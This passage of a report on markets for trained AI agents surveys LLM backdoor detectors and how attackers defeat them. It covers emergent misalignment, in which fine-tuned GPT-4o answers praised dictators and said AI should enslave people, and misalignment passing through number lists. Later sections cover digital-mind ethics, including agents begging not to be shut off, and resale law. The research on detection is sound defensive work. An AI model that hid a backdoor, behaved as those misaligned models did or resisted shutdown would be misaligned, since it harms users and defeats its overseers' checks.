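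An inspector who has the weights can use Microsoft's scanner, which *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026) describes in detail. Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and the scanner gets the models to repeat fragments of them. It then ranks phrases in the fragments by how strongly they draw the model's attention and how predictable they make its answer. The success rates in the table come from AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*.

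Khilar's method also needs the base model and about five ordinary fine-tunes of it, but never runs the suspect model. It subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token. These scores alone are almost useless, because two unrelated clean fine-tunes produce similar rankings (a correlation of 0.78). Khilar therefore calculates how far each token's score is above its average in the clean models. The token with the highest result in the "Quartz ledger:" example was "ledger".

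| Detector | What the inspector needs | Triggers or backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* | Answers to queries | 23 in 1,067 rounds | 2 in 1,185 rounds |
| Microsoft's scanner, in AI News | The weights | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Khilar | The weights, the base model and about five clean fine-tunes | 14 of 14 backdoors | 0 of 6 clean models |

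False alarms add up over repeated rounds of querying. If every round had the average chance of success, an inspector would need about 140 rounds for a 95% chance of finding a trigger. At the observed false-alarm rate, a clean model would have about a one in five chance of producing at least one false alarm over that many rounds. The figures for the other two detectors come from tests on only a few clean models. If Microsoft's scanner wrongly flagged 20% of clean models, it would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13 in its test.

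Microsoft's 41 models each had a fixed bad response. The scanner also reconstructed working triggers for most of the models that wrote insecure code, but Microsoft says such open-ended behaviour is harder to deal with. The company warns that the scanner can miss triggers added as a fingerprint, like the secret questions in the OML proposal.

Khilar's 14 backdoors were in models with fewer than 400 million weights, and Reese and colleagues found that weight-based methods become much less effective in large, complex models. Khilar cites earlier research on poisoned adapters in which detection was perfect for models with 1.5 billion weights but fell to an AUROC of 65% (50% is chance) for models with 7 billion.

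The method also fails against an attacker who knows how it works. Khilar tried several ways of hiding a backdoor from it, and one reduced its success to 0 of 16 models. Another reduced it to zero at every strength tried, without weakening the backdoor or changing the model's ordinary accuracy. Finding a trigger doesn't remove the backdoor either. When Khilar reset all the weights the method examines to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time.

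### When the inspector knows less

Many sellers will not provide a clean model for comparison. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested how well detectors work without one, using about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. They assumed the inspector has the weights and knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but does not know whether there is a trigger or what it is.

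Three automatic search methods never found the trigger, only other strings that made the model misbehave, known as jailbreaks. The researchers also tested about 24,000 random tokens, with the real trigger added to the list, and ranked them by how often they caused the bad behaviour. This identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. An inspector who didn't know the trigger could find a one-token trigger by testing the whole vocabulary, but not a long phrase, unless part of the phrase was enough to cause the behaviour. Hughes and colleagues found that poisoned models can become unusually easy to jailbreak in general, which is a useful warning sign.

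Triggers based on meaning are harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers when they already knew the bad behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) had more success by comparing groups of prompts. In all eight backdoored models, the group that contained the trigger stood out. One model's backdoor responded to users who expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, but ordinary mentions of Harry Potter and obsession with other fictional series also stood out. This is encouraging because an inspector may not need to find the exact trigger, though they would still have to think of something close to it.

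### Side effects of narrow fine-tuning

A model can also behave badly without anyone intending it. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" trojans, which arise when a model learns a false shortcut, such as always associating cows with grass. An attacker can sometimes exploit these as they would a planted backdoor.

Fine-tuning can have much broader side effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks, each with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some praised dictators, gave dangerous advice or claimed that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had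 chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

Models trained on secure code did not change in this way. Neither did models trained on the same flawed code in conversations where the user asked for it, for example for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the change. A plausible explanation is that the models that did change had learned to be the kind of assistant that harms users without telling them, and behaved that way elsewhere too.

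*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared in a model with only half a billion weights. It could be produced by a very small adapter in which, in the notation of the first section, B had a single column and A a single row. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, that would be 8,192 numbers, or 0.05% of the number in the full matrix.

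None of these researchers fine-tuned a model for sale, and they chose training data that was clearly bad, but their results suggest that a seller could cause the same problem by accident. Suppose someone fine-tunes a sales agent on conversations in which successful salespeople exaggerate. The seller confirms that the agent wins customers but never tests how it answers questions about medicine. Neither the seller nor the buyer would then know about the fault, whereas Akerlof assumes that the seller does, so even an honest seller could not disclose it.

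A buyer is much more likely to find this problem than a backdoor, because the bad answers appear on ordinary questions. If 6% of answers are bad, a 50-question test has about a 95% chance of producing at least one bad answer. The problem may also be easy to fix. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples. They also found that a pattern of internal activity they called a "toxic persona" was stronger in the misaligned models and could serve as an early warning.

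But the two kinds of fault can occur together. Betley and colleagues also trained models to write flawed code only when a trigger was present. Those models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the trigger appeared and almost never without it, so they would have passed the 50-question test.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Makers often use one model to write training examples for another, and they can filter out examples that look harmful. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that this filtering may not be enough.

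Researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the lists. The student started from the same base model, GPT-4.1 nano, but had no instruction about owls. When the researchers asked for its favourite animal, it chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

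A more worrying trait, misalignment, also passed from teacher to student. The researchers fine-tuned a teacher on insecure code to make it misaligned, as Betley and colleagues had done, and had it produce lists of numbers. They filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on the remaining lists gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of unrelated questions, whereas students of a normal teacher did so less than 1% of the time.

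The effect usually disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models. It also disappeared when the researchers put the number lists in the student's prompt instead of training the student on them. This suggests that the effect depends on how the student's weights respond to the lists, not on a message about owls that any reader could decode.

Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical explanation for small amounts of training. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's training changes them by a small amount d. Let J be the matrix that shows how the model's outputs on some set of inputs respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs on those inputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. One step of training the student to imitate them changes its weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is a small positive number. The overlap between this change and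 the teacher's is

d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

The overlap cannot be negative, whatever the inputs, so imitating the teacher on lists of numbers tends to move the student in the teacher's direction on everything else too. If the two models start with different weights, the same change d has a different effect on each, and the argument fails.

The researchers also showed this with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They gave the teacher extra outputs unrelated to digits, and trained the student to copy only those outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognised more than half of the digits it was tested on, although its training had included no digits. This worked only when both networks started with the same weights.

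The students in these experiments trained only on a teacher's output. A maker would probably mix that output with other data, which should weaken the effect. A favourite animal is also a very simple trait. But the effect requires a shared base model, and Laufer and colleagues' study of model descent shows that shared base models are common in secondary markets.

Suppose a maker accidentally produces a misaligned model and uses it to write 10,000 bookkeeping examples, which contain nothing objectionable. A second maker buys the examples and uses them to fine-tune a model from the same base. That model could pick up some of the misalignment, and neither the second maker nor its customers could find the cause by reading the data. If 20 makers bought the examples, their models might share the fault, which would add to the risk of correlated failure. The family trees on Hugging Face might not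 show the connection, because none of the 20 models descends from the one that wrote the examples.

Makers could reduce this risk by using a teacher with a different base model. To check this, a buyer would need to know which model generated the training data and which base model it was built on.

### Testing where a model came from

Sellers sometimes misstate a model's origins, but a provenance test can estimate them without the seller's help. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test in which an inspector sends the same prompts to the suspect model and a possible parent, then measures how similar their outputs are. The inspector also compares the suspect with models known to be unrelated. If the suspect resembles the possible parent significantly more than it resembles the unrelated models, it is probably a descendant. The test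 needs no access to the weights, so it also works on a model offered only for rent.

Nikolić and colleagues tried a test for identifying a model's descendants on more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion weights. The test found 80 to 90% of the true descendants, and 90 to 95% of the models it flagged were descendants. For every 100 true descendants, it would typically find 85, miss 15 and wrongly flag about seven other models.

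A larger share of accusations would be false if true descendants were rarer than in the experiment. Suppose half the pairs in a trial are related, the test finds 85% of those, and 92% of its identifications are correct. It then wrongly flags about 7% of the unrelated pairs. In a market where only 5% of pairs were related, more than 60% of the same test's identifications would be wrong. A positive result is a good reason to ask the seller questions, but weak evidence that the seller has broken a licence.

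Merged models have more than one parent, so *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that lists a model's probable ancestors. The inspector supplies a set of candidate models and chooses a confidence level, such as 95%. The method guarantees that, with at least that probability, the list includes every true ancestor in the set. It cannot identify ancestors outside the set.

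If someone discovers a fault in a base model, buyers can use a provenance test to check whether their own models descend from it. The test can also identify the base model an inspector needs to use Khilar's method. But it cannot show what a seller added later, so a model that descends from a reputable company's base can still contain a backdoor.

### What a pre-sale inspection could certify

An independent inspector could confidently confirm which file they had examined by its hash, and could check it for malicious programs with ordinary security software. Microsoft distinguishes such programs from poisoned weights.

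The inspector could also estimate an upper limit on how often a model makes ordinary errors. If the model answers 3,000 randomly chosen questions without a serious failure, the inspector can say with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 questions of that kind. This limit doesn't cover sabotage, because an attacker doesn't choose questions at random.

An inspector checking for backdoors could report the scan result and the scanner's error rates. Suppose one model in 100 has a backdoor of the type Microsoft's scanner is best at finding, and the scanner wrongly flags 5% of clean models. Out of 1,000 models, it would catch about nine of the ten with backdoors and also flag about 50 clean ones. A flagged model would have only a 15% chance of containing a backdoor, so the inspector would have to investigate further before accusing anyone. A model that passed would have about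 a one in 800 chance of containing one, down from one in 100 before the scan.

This improvement would shrink if sellers adapted, because anyone with a copy of a scanner can keep changing a model until it passes. Khilar's experiments show that doing so need not weaken the backdoor. Inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, but outsiders would then find it harder to judge whether a certificate was reliable, and inspectors still could not honestly certify that a model has no backdoor.

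A certificate would also apply only to one version of the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open-weight models are often modified many times by different people, any of whom could add harmful behaviour. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) built models that behaved normally at full precision but badly after quantisation, which rounds the weights. An inspector would therefore have to test the quantised copy that buyers will run.

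The inspector would have to test an agent's instructions, memory and tools together with its model. None of the experiments in this section tested that combination in an agent with months of accumulated memory. The result would also quickly go out of date for an agent like Felix, which edits its own files every night.

The more reliable scans require the model's weights, but a seller who gives them to every interested buyer gives away the product. A trusted laboratory could examine the weights under a confidentiality agreement, but this would be expensive for a $49 product and impossible for all 3 million models on Hugging Face. Reese and colleagues recommend combining tests before use with filters and monitoring afterwards. The buyer of an agent can also limit which accounts it can use, so that an undetected trigger would do less damage.

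## A fictional market in raised digital beings, and whether selling copies is wrong

If a trained agent could suffer, selling copies might wrong the agent. Philosophers use the term "moral patient" for a being whose interests count for its own sake. Nobody has shown that any agent now on sale is one, so the fullest account of a trade in moral patients is fictional. *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (Chiang, 2010), a science fiction novella, follows a group of digital beings called digients for more than a decade. They start from a common design, their owners raise them for years, and companies then want to buy copies.

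### The rise and fall of a product

The company Blue Gamma breeds digients with a software "genome" called Neuroblast and sells them as talking pets that live in Data Earth, an online world. It selects them for temperament as well as intelligence. Ana Alvarado, a trainer who used to work in a zoo, flags any digient that seems resentful, and Blue Gamma drops its genome from the next generation. When one digient swears a few days before the launch, the company restores all of them to a version saved three days earlier. They lose everything they have learned since, including the first time they rolled down a hill.

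Most customers buy infants and teach them to speak. Half the digients have the genome of one of Blue Gamma's mascots, but the same genome can produce different personalities. Marco and Polo, two panda-like mascots, are identical in design, but Marco, who is two years older, is outgoing and Polo is cautious. The company in effect sells a base model, which each owner then raises.

About 100,000 people buy digients in the first year. Blue Gamma, the company that sells them, makes its money from virtual food, so it needs customers to keep their pets running. As the digients grow up, they become more demanding, and many owners suspend them, which means stopping the program and storing the file. A new breed designed to stay docile sells poorly, and Blue Gamma closes. Volunteers run shelters for unwanted digients but find few people willing to take them. Ana adopts a mascot named Jax, and Derek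 Brooks, who designed the digients' bodies, adopts Marco and Polo.

Demand later returns for digients that can work. Bryce Talbot trains one named Andro, built on a different genome, as his personal assistant. The software company VirlFriday tries some copies, but they will work only for Talbot. The company disguises each new owner's face and voice as Talbot's, but this fools the copies for a couple of hours at most. VirlFriday then buys Andro's genome and all his saved states, and hires Talbot to retrain him from earlier states. After several years it has a version that will work for anyone, and sells hundreds of thousands of copies. This business resembles the sale of a matured agent like Felix much more closely than the pet business does.

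### Stolen copies

Activists who oppose private ownership of data publish ways to break Data Earth's security. Someone uses them to copy a digient named Nyyti, a classmate of Jax's. The thief disables the "circuit-breakers" that Blue Gamma installed to protect digients from torture, and posts a video of the copy in agony. Ana suspends Jax at once to keep him safe, although she had told him she would not. The platform's owner fixes the security flaw within a month but cannot find the copies people are running privately.

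Researchers also collect copies of digients who can read, and leave them on islands full of books to see whether they will found a civilisation, but they don't. Some owners donate copies for this because they are tired of paying for lessons and believe that the copies aren't suffering.

The thief takes nothing from the original Nyyti, who still has his owner and his lessons. If anyone in the video is a victim, it is the copy, which did not exist until the theft. A law that treats copying only as an injury to the owner would not cover harm to the copy. The philosophers Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative principles, that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking.

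### Binary Desire's offer

Data Earth eventually merges into a newer platform that cannot run Neuroblast. The 20 or so remaining owners keep their digients in a private, almost empty copy of the old world, and cannot afford to have the software rewritten.

Binary Desire, which makes sex dolls, offers to pay in exchange for the right to make and sell copies of the group's digients. It would train the copies for at least two years and edit their "reward maps", the settings that determine what they enjoy, so that each falls in love with a particular customer. If the bond did not form, the company would restore an earlier state and try again. The contract keeps the circuit-breakers and allows only sex without coercion. The owners would keep the originals.

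The company's representative, Jennifer Chase, argues that people don't choose to become sexual either, and that many end up with desires that make them miserable. Her company would match each copy with a compatible partner. Ana has no objection in principle to sex between humans and digients, but she argues that a customer who can adjust a partner until it suits him never has to accommodate it. She says the owners could also give their digients enough virtual endorphin to be happy living in a closet, but care about them too much to do so. Derek wonders whether a sexual side would lead more people to love the digients, which might be good for them.

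Marco wants to accept Binary Desire's offer. "All things I like now, I like because Blue Gamma made me like," he tells Derek. He sees nothing wrong with editing a digient if the digient agrees first. He suggests that one copy of him work for Binary Desire and another become a corporation, so that he could legally own property and make contracts, much like the self-owning agents on Ethereum. When Derek says he is not ready to be a corporation, Marco asks whether being ready just means always agreeing with Derek.

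Derek signs with mixed motives. He is in love with Ana, who is about to take a job that would require her to wear a drug patch that makes her fond of the digients she trains. Binary Desire's money means she doesn't have to take the job.

### Whether Marco can consent

Bostrom and Shulman hold that if an AI is capable of informed consent, nobody should make it work without that consent. They add that consent may not be enough, especially when someone has engineered it.

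Marco understands that the edit would make him like things he does not like now, and that editing his own reward map would be dangerous because one mistake could take away his wish to correct it. Ana doubts that he has enough experience to decide, because he has never had a job or a romance and this decision would commit a copy to both, possibly forever. Derek later reflects that the digients cannot gain such experience while they are confined to an empty world, so her standard might never let them decide anything. That is a good reason to get them out, but Marco still lacks the understanding that experience would give him.

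Chase says that the digients will face no coercion, not even economic coercion. But if everyone refuses, Marco stays in a deserted world with no other prospect of leaving. People often validly accept jobs under financial pressure, so this pressure does not by itself show that Marco's consent would be invalid. A bigger problem is that Derek decides whether Marco is competent, and Derek gains if he decides that Marco is. Anyone selling a real agent that might be a moral patient would have the same conflict of interest. An independent guardian with no share in the proceeds would be a better judge.

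*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) discusses consent through the imaginary case of Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain whose makers train her and sell copies. Bradley and Saad argue that evidence of consent has to be stronger when a procedure would normally do serious harm and mainly benefits someone else. A surgeon should require stronger evidence from a person who offers a kidney to a stranger than from a patient who needs routine treatment. Binary Desire's edit is closer to the kidney donation, and a few conversations with Derek would not meet that standard.

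### Whether his consent binds a copy

The Marco who agrees will stay with Derek, and a copy that remembers agreeing will go to Binary Desire. Bostrom and Shulman point out that we hold people responsible for what their earlier selves did, and suggest that several instances of one AI might share rights and responsibilities in a similar way. On that view, Marco's promise binds the copy just as it would bind Marco the next morning.

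The copy does all the work, but Marco gets the new platform. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) leaves open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. If the copy is a new person, Marco has volunteered someone else to do the work.

Marco may be making a mistake even if the copy is not a new person. Suppose Binary Desire sells 1,000 copies. Afterwards, 1,001 beings remember being Marco, and 1,000 of them belong to customers. If each has an equal claim to be him, he should decide as if he will almost certainly wake up at Binary Desire. If he agrees because he expects to stay at home, he has misunderstood the offer. So whether or not the copy is a new person, Marco should ask whether he would accept its position himself, without knowing that he will be the one who stays.

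Consent may also not last. People may leave a job or a relationship that they entered freely, but if a copy changed its mind, Binary Desire could restore it to its state the day before. A company can even get consent by trying repeatedly. If a digient says yes on only one attempt in 20, 60 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one yes, and the customer will meet only the version that agreed. Bradley and Saad make a related point about Emma, whose mind changes so much during training that her consent at one stage does not show that she would consent at another.

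Saved states could protect a digient too. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier version of a mind observe the effects of a change and then approve or veto it. An unedited Marco could watch an edited copy for a year before Binary Desire sold more copies. He would judge by his present values and with much better information. But after a veto, the company would still have to decide what to do with the edited copy, which might be content and want to stay as it is. It could let that copy live on and make no others.

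### Whether wanting the work removes the wrong

Some philosophers defend Marco's argument. Bradley and Saad describe Steve Petersen's "Person-o-matic", an imaginary machine that makes artificial people to order. Petersen argues that it is permissible to make people who want above all to serve us, because the servant did not exist before and so had no wishes to override, and once made it gets what it most wants. Bostrom and Shulman agree that designing an AI to have particular motivations is not wrong in general, though some ways of doing it may be.

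Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza test this idea with Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft built to dive into the Sun and send back data. It looks forward to the dive, takes enormous pleasure in it and approves of having been made that way. In Bradley and Saad's summary, Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that if the mission is trivial, a probe so willing to die for it lacks self-respect, and creating it is wrong. Another objection is that the maker gives the probe no chance to reflect on its values and change them.

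Bradley and Saad add that training differs from both examples. Emma's makers cannot set her values at the start, so they have to reshape a mind that already has some. Blue Gamma and Binary Desire differ in the same way. Blue Gamma gave digients a taste for food before they had any preferences to override, and left them to develop their own favourites. Binary Desire would take a mind that has had preferences for years and direct its love at one customer.

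If Binary Desire defends the edit by saying that it creates a new being, with no earlier wishes to override, the company can no longer rely on Marco's consent. His agreement cannot bind a new being, and the edit would also have ended the life of the copy that woke up remembering him.

How much the altered desires matter also depends on what makes a life go well. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a digital mind that wants someone to press a particular red button at least once. If a good life consists only of satisfied preferences, one press could make this mind's life a great success. Other theories also require friendship, knowledge or achievement, and Ana's closet example relies on the same intuition. Bostrom and Shulman want makers to create minds that are likely to approve of having been created, and to avoid creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve.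 Without the second condition, a maker could design a miserable mind to approve of its own creation.

Editing a copy to want its work can therefore remove the frustration of doing unwanted tasks, but it does not give the copy a way to leave or reconsider. Chase tells Derek that customers will be free to incorporate their copies, and she expects many to do so, but this leaves the copy's freedom up to the customer.

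### How a sale multiplies the possible victims

If people can mistreat one digient, selling copies gives more people the chance. If a company sells 100,000 copies and 1% of the buyers are cruel, there will be 1,000 victims. A copy can also run faster than a human brain. At 1,000 times the speed, a weekend of abuse would feel like five and a half years to the copy.

Ordinary commercial practice could harm digital minds even if nobody treats them cruelly. Shulman and Bostrom expect pressure to delete older minds and replace them with copies of the latest version, which could produce enormous numbers of very short lives. If death is bad because it deprives someone of the life they could have had, each replacement is a serious loss. Suspending a mind is less harmful, but in the story a digient named Tibo is still upset to discover that he has missed a month.

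A seller might reply that the other 99,000 copies have good lives they would not otherwise have had. Someone who cares only about total welfare could accept that reply. Bradley and Saad deny that benefits to some individuals make up for wrongs to others, because a thief does not make up for robbing one person by giving a stranger a generous present. Their argument shows that the victims still have a complaint, but not that every sale is wrong. Animal shelters place dogs in homes knowing that a few owners will mistreat them, and most people think this is acceptable if the shelter takes reasonable care.

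Reasonable care is harder for the seller of a digient than for an animal shelter, because the shelter can visit a dog in its new home but the seller cannot see into the buyer's computer. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society may have to inspect private computers capable of running digital minds. They suggest a digital inspector that reports any crime and then erases everything else it saw. Such inspections would be a drastic intrusion if the minds turned out not to matter morally.

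Contracts have limits too. Chase warns the owners that other companies may reserve the right to resell digients with the circuit-breakers disabled. Her company promises not to, but that promise would not bind a thief. If each of 1,000 buyers has a 0.1% chance of losing the file to a thief in a given year, there is a 63% chance of at least one theft that year, and the thief could make any number of copies from a single file. Keeping the digients on the seller's own machines and renting out their time would leave far fewer places to steal from.

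### Bryson's case for owning robots

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson would avoid these problems by never building anyone like Marco. In her 2010 essay *Robots Should Be Slaves*, she argues that people design robots and so decide what robots want and need. In her view, making a robot to which we owed duties would be a bad choice, because it would divert care from human beings and let makers shift responsibility onto their machines. Despite the title, she does not defend owning persons, because the robots she wants people to own are tools. On this view, people may sell as many copies of a tool as they like, but a company that creates a moral patient has already done wrong, well before it sells a copy.

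Exponential Appliances, a robot maker in the novella, wants much the same thing. It turns the digients down because it is looking for products, not employees. Ana thinks the company will never get what it wants, because good judgement comes only from years of experience, and each copy of a being with that experience deserves some respect.

Today's language models undermine part of her argument. They acquired broad skills from enormous amounts of text without anyone raising them for 20 years, which makes Bryson's capable tool look more feasible than it does in the story. However, makers can follow Bryson's rule only if they know which designs would produce a moral patient, and nobody currently knows that.

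### What is known about present systems

In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and eight co-authors argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or have morally significant agency in the near future, though they do not claim that current systems are conscious. They conclude that companies should acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for signs of consciousness and agency, and prepare policies for treating them appropriately.

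One objection is that almost anything could have a tiny chance of being conscious. If that chance gave every agent full rights, owners could not delete faulty agents, and sellers could exploit buyers' sympathy by making agents that beg not to be switched off. The reply is that precautions can be proportionate. Storing an agent's files costs very little, whereas giving it a veto over repairs could be dangerous.

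Copying makes the uncertainty harder to manage. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that a design is a moral patient, and a company sells a million copies. The expected number of moral patients is 1,000, but because the copies are identical, the actual number is probably either zero or a million, as with failures in identical copies.

The evidence about existing systems is limited. Bostrom and Shulman say that many popular theories are compatible with some current systems having a small degree of consciousness and moral status. They note that a program trained by rewards to control a virtual animal could meet the behavioural tests for pain in real animals by learning to avoid injury, protect a damaged limb and look for a painkiller. They accept that it might still lack some internal feature that matters.

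Neither a language model's claim to be suffering nor its denial is good evidence of whether it is suffering, because models learn from human descriptions of feelings and their developers train them in how to talk about themselves. This is especially clear with agents built from text files. The owner of an OpenClaw agent can write in SOUL.md that the agent loves its work, and later change the line.

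In November 2025 Anthropic took one of the cheaper precautions, promising to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they had about future models, though it did not promise to act on those preferences. Bostrom and Shulman had suggested a similar policy of preservation, because people could compensate the AIs later if they turned out to be owed something.

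This promise does not cover what other people build on Anthropic's models. Eliason and his buyers have to keep Felix's memory and instructions themselves. Once Anthropic retires the model that Felix ran on, they will have to run those files on another model, even though the old weights are still in storage. Similarly, when the Neuroblast owners' platform closes, they still have the files but nowhere suitable to run them.

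### The worker an agent imitates

An agent may imitate a real person, whose moral status is not in doubt. Felix's memory includes a file of its owner's habits and rules. An employer may have much more material for imitating a worker, such as years of the worker's emails, reports and recorded calls.

Philosophers have proposed a principle for "digital duplicates", programs that partly recreate a real person and can act with some independence. Making and using one is permissible if five conditions hold:

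- the person gives informed consent and continues to consent while the duplicate is in use
- the duplicate does at least some good
- people who deal with it know that it is a duplicate
- those responsible take appropriate steps to prevent harm
- the situation does not call for the real person.

Meeting all five conditions is enough to make a duplicate permissible. A duplicate that fails one could still be defensible, but its maker would need another argument.

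Suppose an insurance company trains an agent on the reports and calls of a claims assessor with 20 years' experience. It sells copies to 200 smaller insurers for $5,000 each and takes in $1 million. The conditions apply here because buyers want an agent that decides claims as she would. They would not apply if the company had trained the agent on the combined work of 400 assessors and it resembled none of them.

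The agent could easily do some good, for example by settling claims faster. The buyers could tell claimants that they are dealing with a copy, though the seller cannot make sure of this. Routine claims probably don't need a human assessor, but a family disputing a claim after a death might reasonably expect one.

Consent is much harder, because the assessor would have to know who was copying her and why, be able to try the agent before its release, and agree again if its use changed. An employment contract may give the company ownership of her reports, but that is not consent to a program that imitates her. She might also fear losing her job if she refused, so the company would have to make refusal safe.

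She must also be able to withdraw her consent, but the company cannot recall 200 delivered files. The sale of copies as it stands therefore fails the consent condition at any price. Renting could meet the condition because the company could still switch the agent off.

The company might answer that people often make permanent deals. An author cannot recall every copy of a book, and an actor cannot withdraw a film. A worker who understood the terms could perhaps sell a fixed version of herself. But unlike a book, that version would keep making new decisions in her manner, in situations she never considered. A licence that expires after a few years would be a reasonable compromise, provided that the copies stop working when it expires.

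The company would also have to deal with the harm to her. Other insurers have less reason to hire her once they can buy her duplicate for $5,000. If they know whom the duplicate imitates, its mistakes could damage her reputation, even when the insurers' own edits caused them. The company could leave her name off the product, give her a way to report errors and pay her a royalty. A 10% royalty would give her $100,000 of the $1 million.

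Many employers may prefer an agent designed for the job to a copy of one employee with all her faults, so they would lose little by respecting a worker's refusal to be copied. The temptation to ignore a refusal is greater where customers want a particular person, such as a well-known lecturer. Universities in Canada and the United Kingdom have already used recorded lectures after the lecturers had died. Unlike a recording, a duplicate would answer new questions in the lecturer's voice. The dead cannot withdraw consent, so a university that wanted such a duplicate would have to ask while the lecturer was alive, and ask separately whether it could sell copies to other universities.

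## Court rulings on who may resell a digital copy

Copyright gives the owner of a work separate rights to copy it and to distribute copies. Under a rule called exhaustion, or first sale in the United States, the owner's right to control the distribution of a particular copy ends once the owner has sold it. A second-hand bookshop therefore needs no permission from authors to resell their books, but it may not print new copies.

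The rule matters mainly to buyers. Eliason can sell the text he wrote for Felix because he owns whatever rights exist in it. A customer who wants to resell Felix must rely on exhaustion or get Eliason's permission. A maker who resells someone else's model must likewise rely on exhaustion or get permission from the rights holder. The leading cases concern software, e-books, music and seeds, so any conclusion about agents is an inference from them.

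### UsedSoft v Oracle: used software in Europe

Oracle's customers downloaded its database software and paid once for a non-transferable licence with no time limit. Oracle sued UsedSoft, a German dealer that bought licences companies no longer needed and resold them to new customers, who downloaded the program from Oracle's website.

In *UsedSoft v Oracle* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union largely sided with UsedSoft. It held that a supplier sells a copy when it grants permanent use of it for a fee that reflects its value. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the court wanted to keep exhaustion effective, because suppliers could otherwise have avoided it by calling every sale a licence. A supplier therefore cannot prevent resale by adding a clause that forbids it, according to Agence Europe's *Used licences allow use of downloaded programmes*.

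The court set two limits. A company with a licence for more users than it needs may not split the licence and sell the surplus. A seller must also make their own copy unusable, because the first sale exhausts only the distribution right. Anyone who sells a copy and keeps using the program has two copies where Oracle sold one, which infringes the reproduction right.

Suppose a European firm pays €5,000 for permanent use of an accounting agent, and the agent counts as software. The firm could sell the agent to a competitor and delete its own copy, even if the contract forbade resale. If it sold ten clones, it would have made ten reproductions without permission. Deleting the original afterwards would not help, because the ruling allows only one copy to move to a new owner.

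It is difficult to prove that a seller has deleted their copy. Goodwin's *EU Court of Justice Rules First Sale Doctrine Applies to Software Downloads* (2012) notes that the court allowed suppliers to use product keys to address this problem. The new keys issued on a transfer under blockchain standards are similar, but they cannot disable files the seller has already decrypted.

The ruling covers a program with the copyright holder's own corrections and updates, but EU law gives the holder a separate right over adaptations by others. A firm that has fine-tuned its agent for a year may therefore have no right to resell the improved version. The court's definition of a sale also requires a fee, so someone who downloaded an open-weight model for free probably cannot rely on the ruling.

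### Tom Kabinet: e-books

The Court of Justice reached the opposite result for e-books in 2019. Tom Kabinet, a Dutch website, sold "second-hand" e-books to members of its reading club. Some of these came from members, who had to promise to delete their own copies. The court held that supplying an e-book by download falls under the right of communication to the public, which a sale does not exhaust, so only physical books can be resold without permission.

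The court distinguished *UsedSoft* because software has its own directive, which treats downloads and discs alike. It also reasoned that a used e-book is as good as a new one and costs almost nothing to pass on, so a second-hand market would hurt publishers more than the trade in worn paperbacks does.

This is a problem for anyone hoping to resell Felix, which consists of text files. A buyer could argue that the files are software because they direct a machine, but a file that describes a persona looks more like a short book. In 2024, France's highest civil court also refused to apply *UsedSoft* to a mixed product, downloaded video games, which combine a program with pictures, music and a story. Weights are hard to classify too, since they are numbers that a program reads.

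The court's economic reason applies even more strongly to agents. A used agent may be better than a new one, so it could take sales from the original seller even at a higher price. But the reseller may have done the work that improved it.

### Vernor and ReDigi: licences and downloads in the United States

Timothy Vernor bought used copies of AutoCAD, a design program made by Autodesk, from an architecture firm and sold them on eBay. The firm had agreed to destroy them when it bought a cheaper upgrade. In 2010, the federal appeals court for the western states held that Vernor could not resell them, because the firm had never owned its copies. Under the court's test, a customer has only a licence if the copyright holder

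- states that it is granting a licence
- significantly restricts transfer
- imposes notable restrictions on use.

A shop that sells agents can meet this test with a page of standard terms. Its customers would then have no right to resell their copies, even though they paid once and could keep the files forever. In Europe, the same payment would suggest that the shop had sold the copies.

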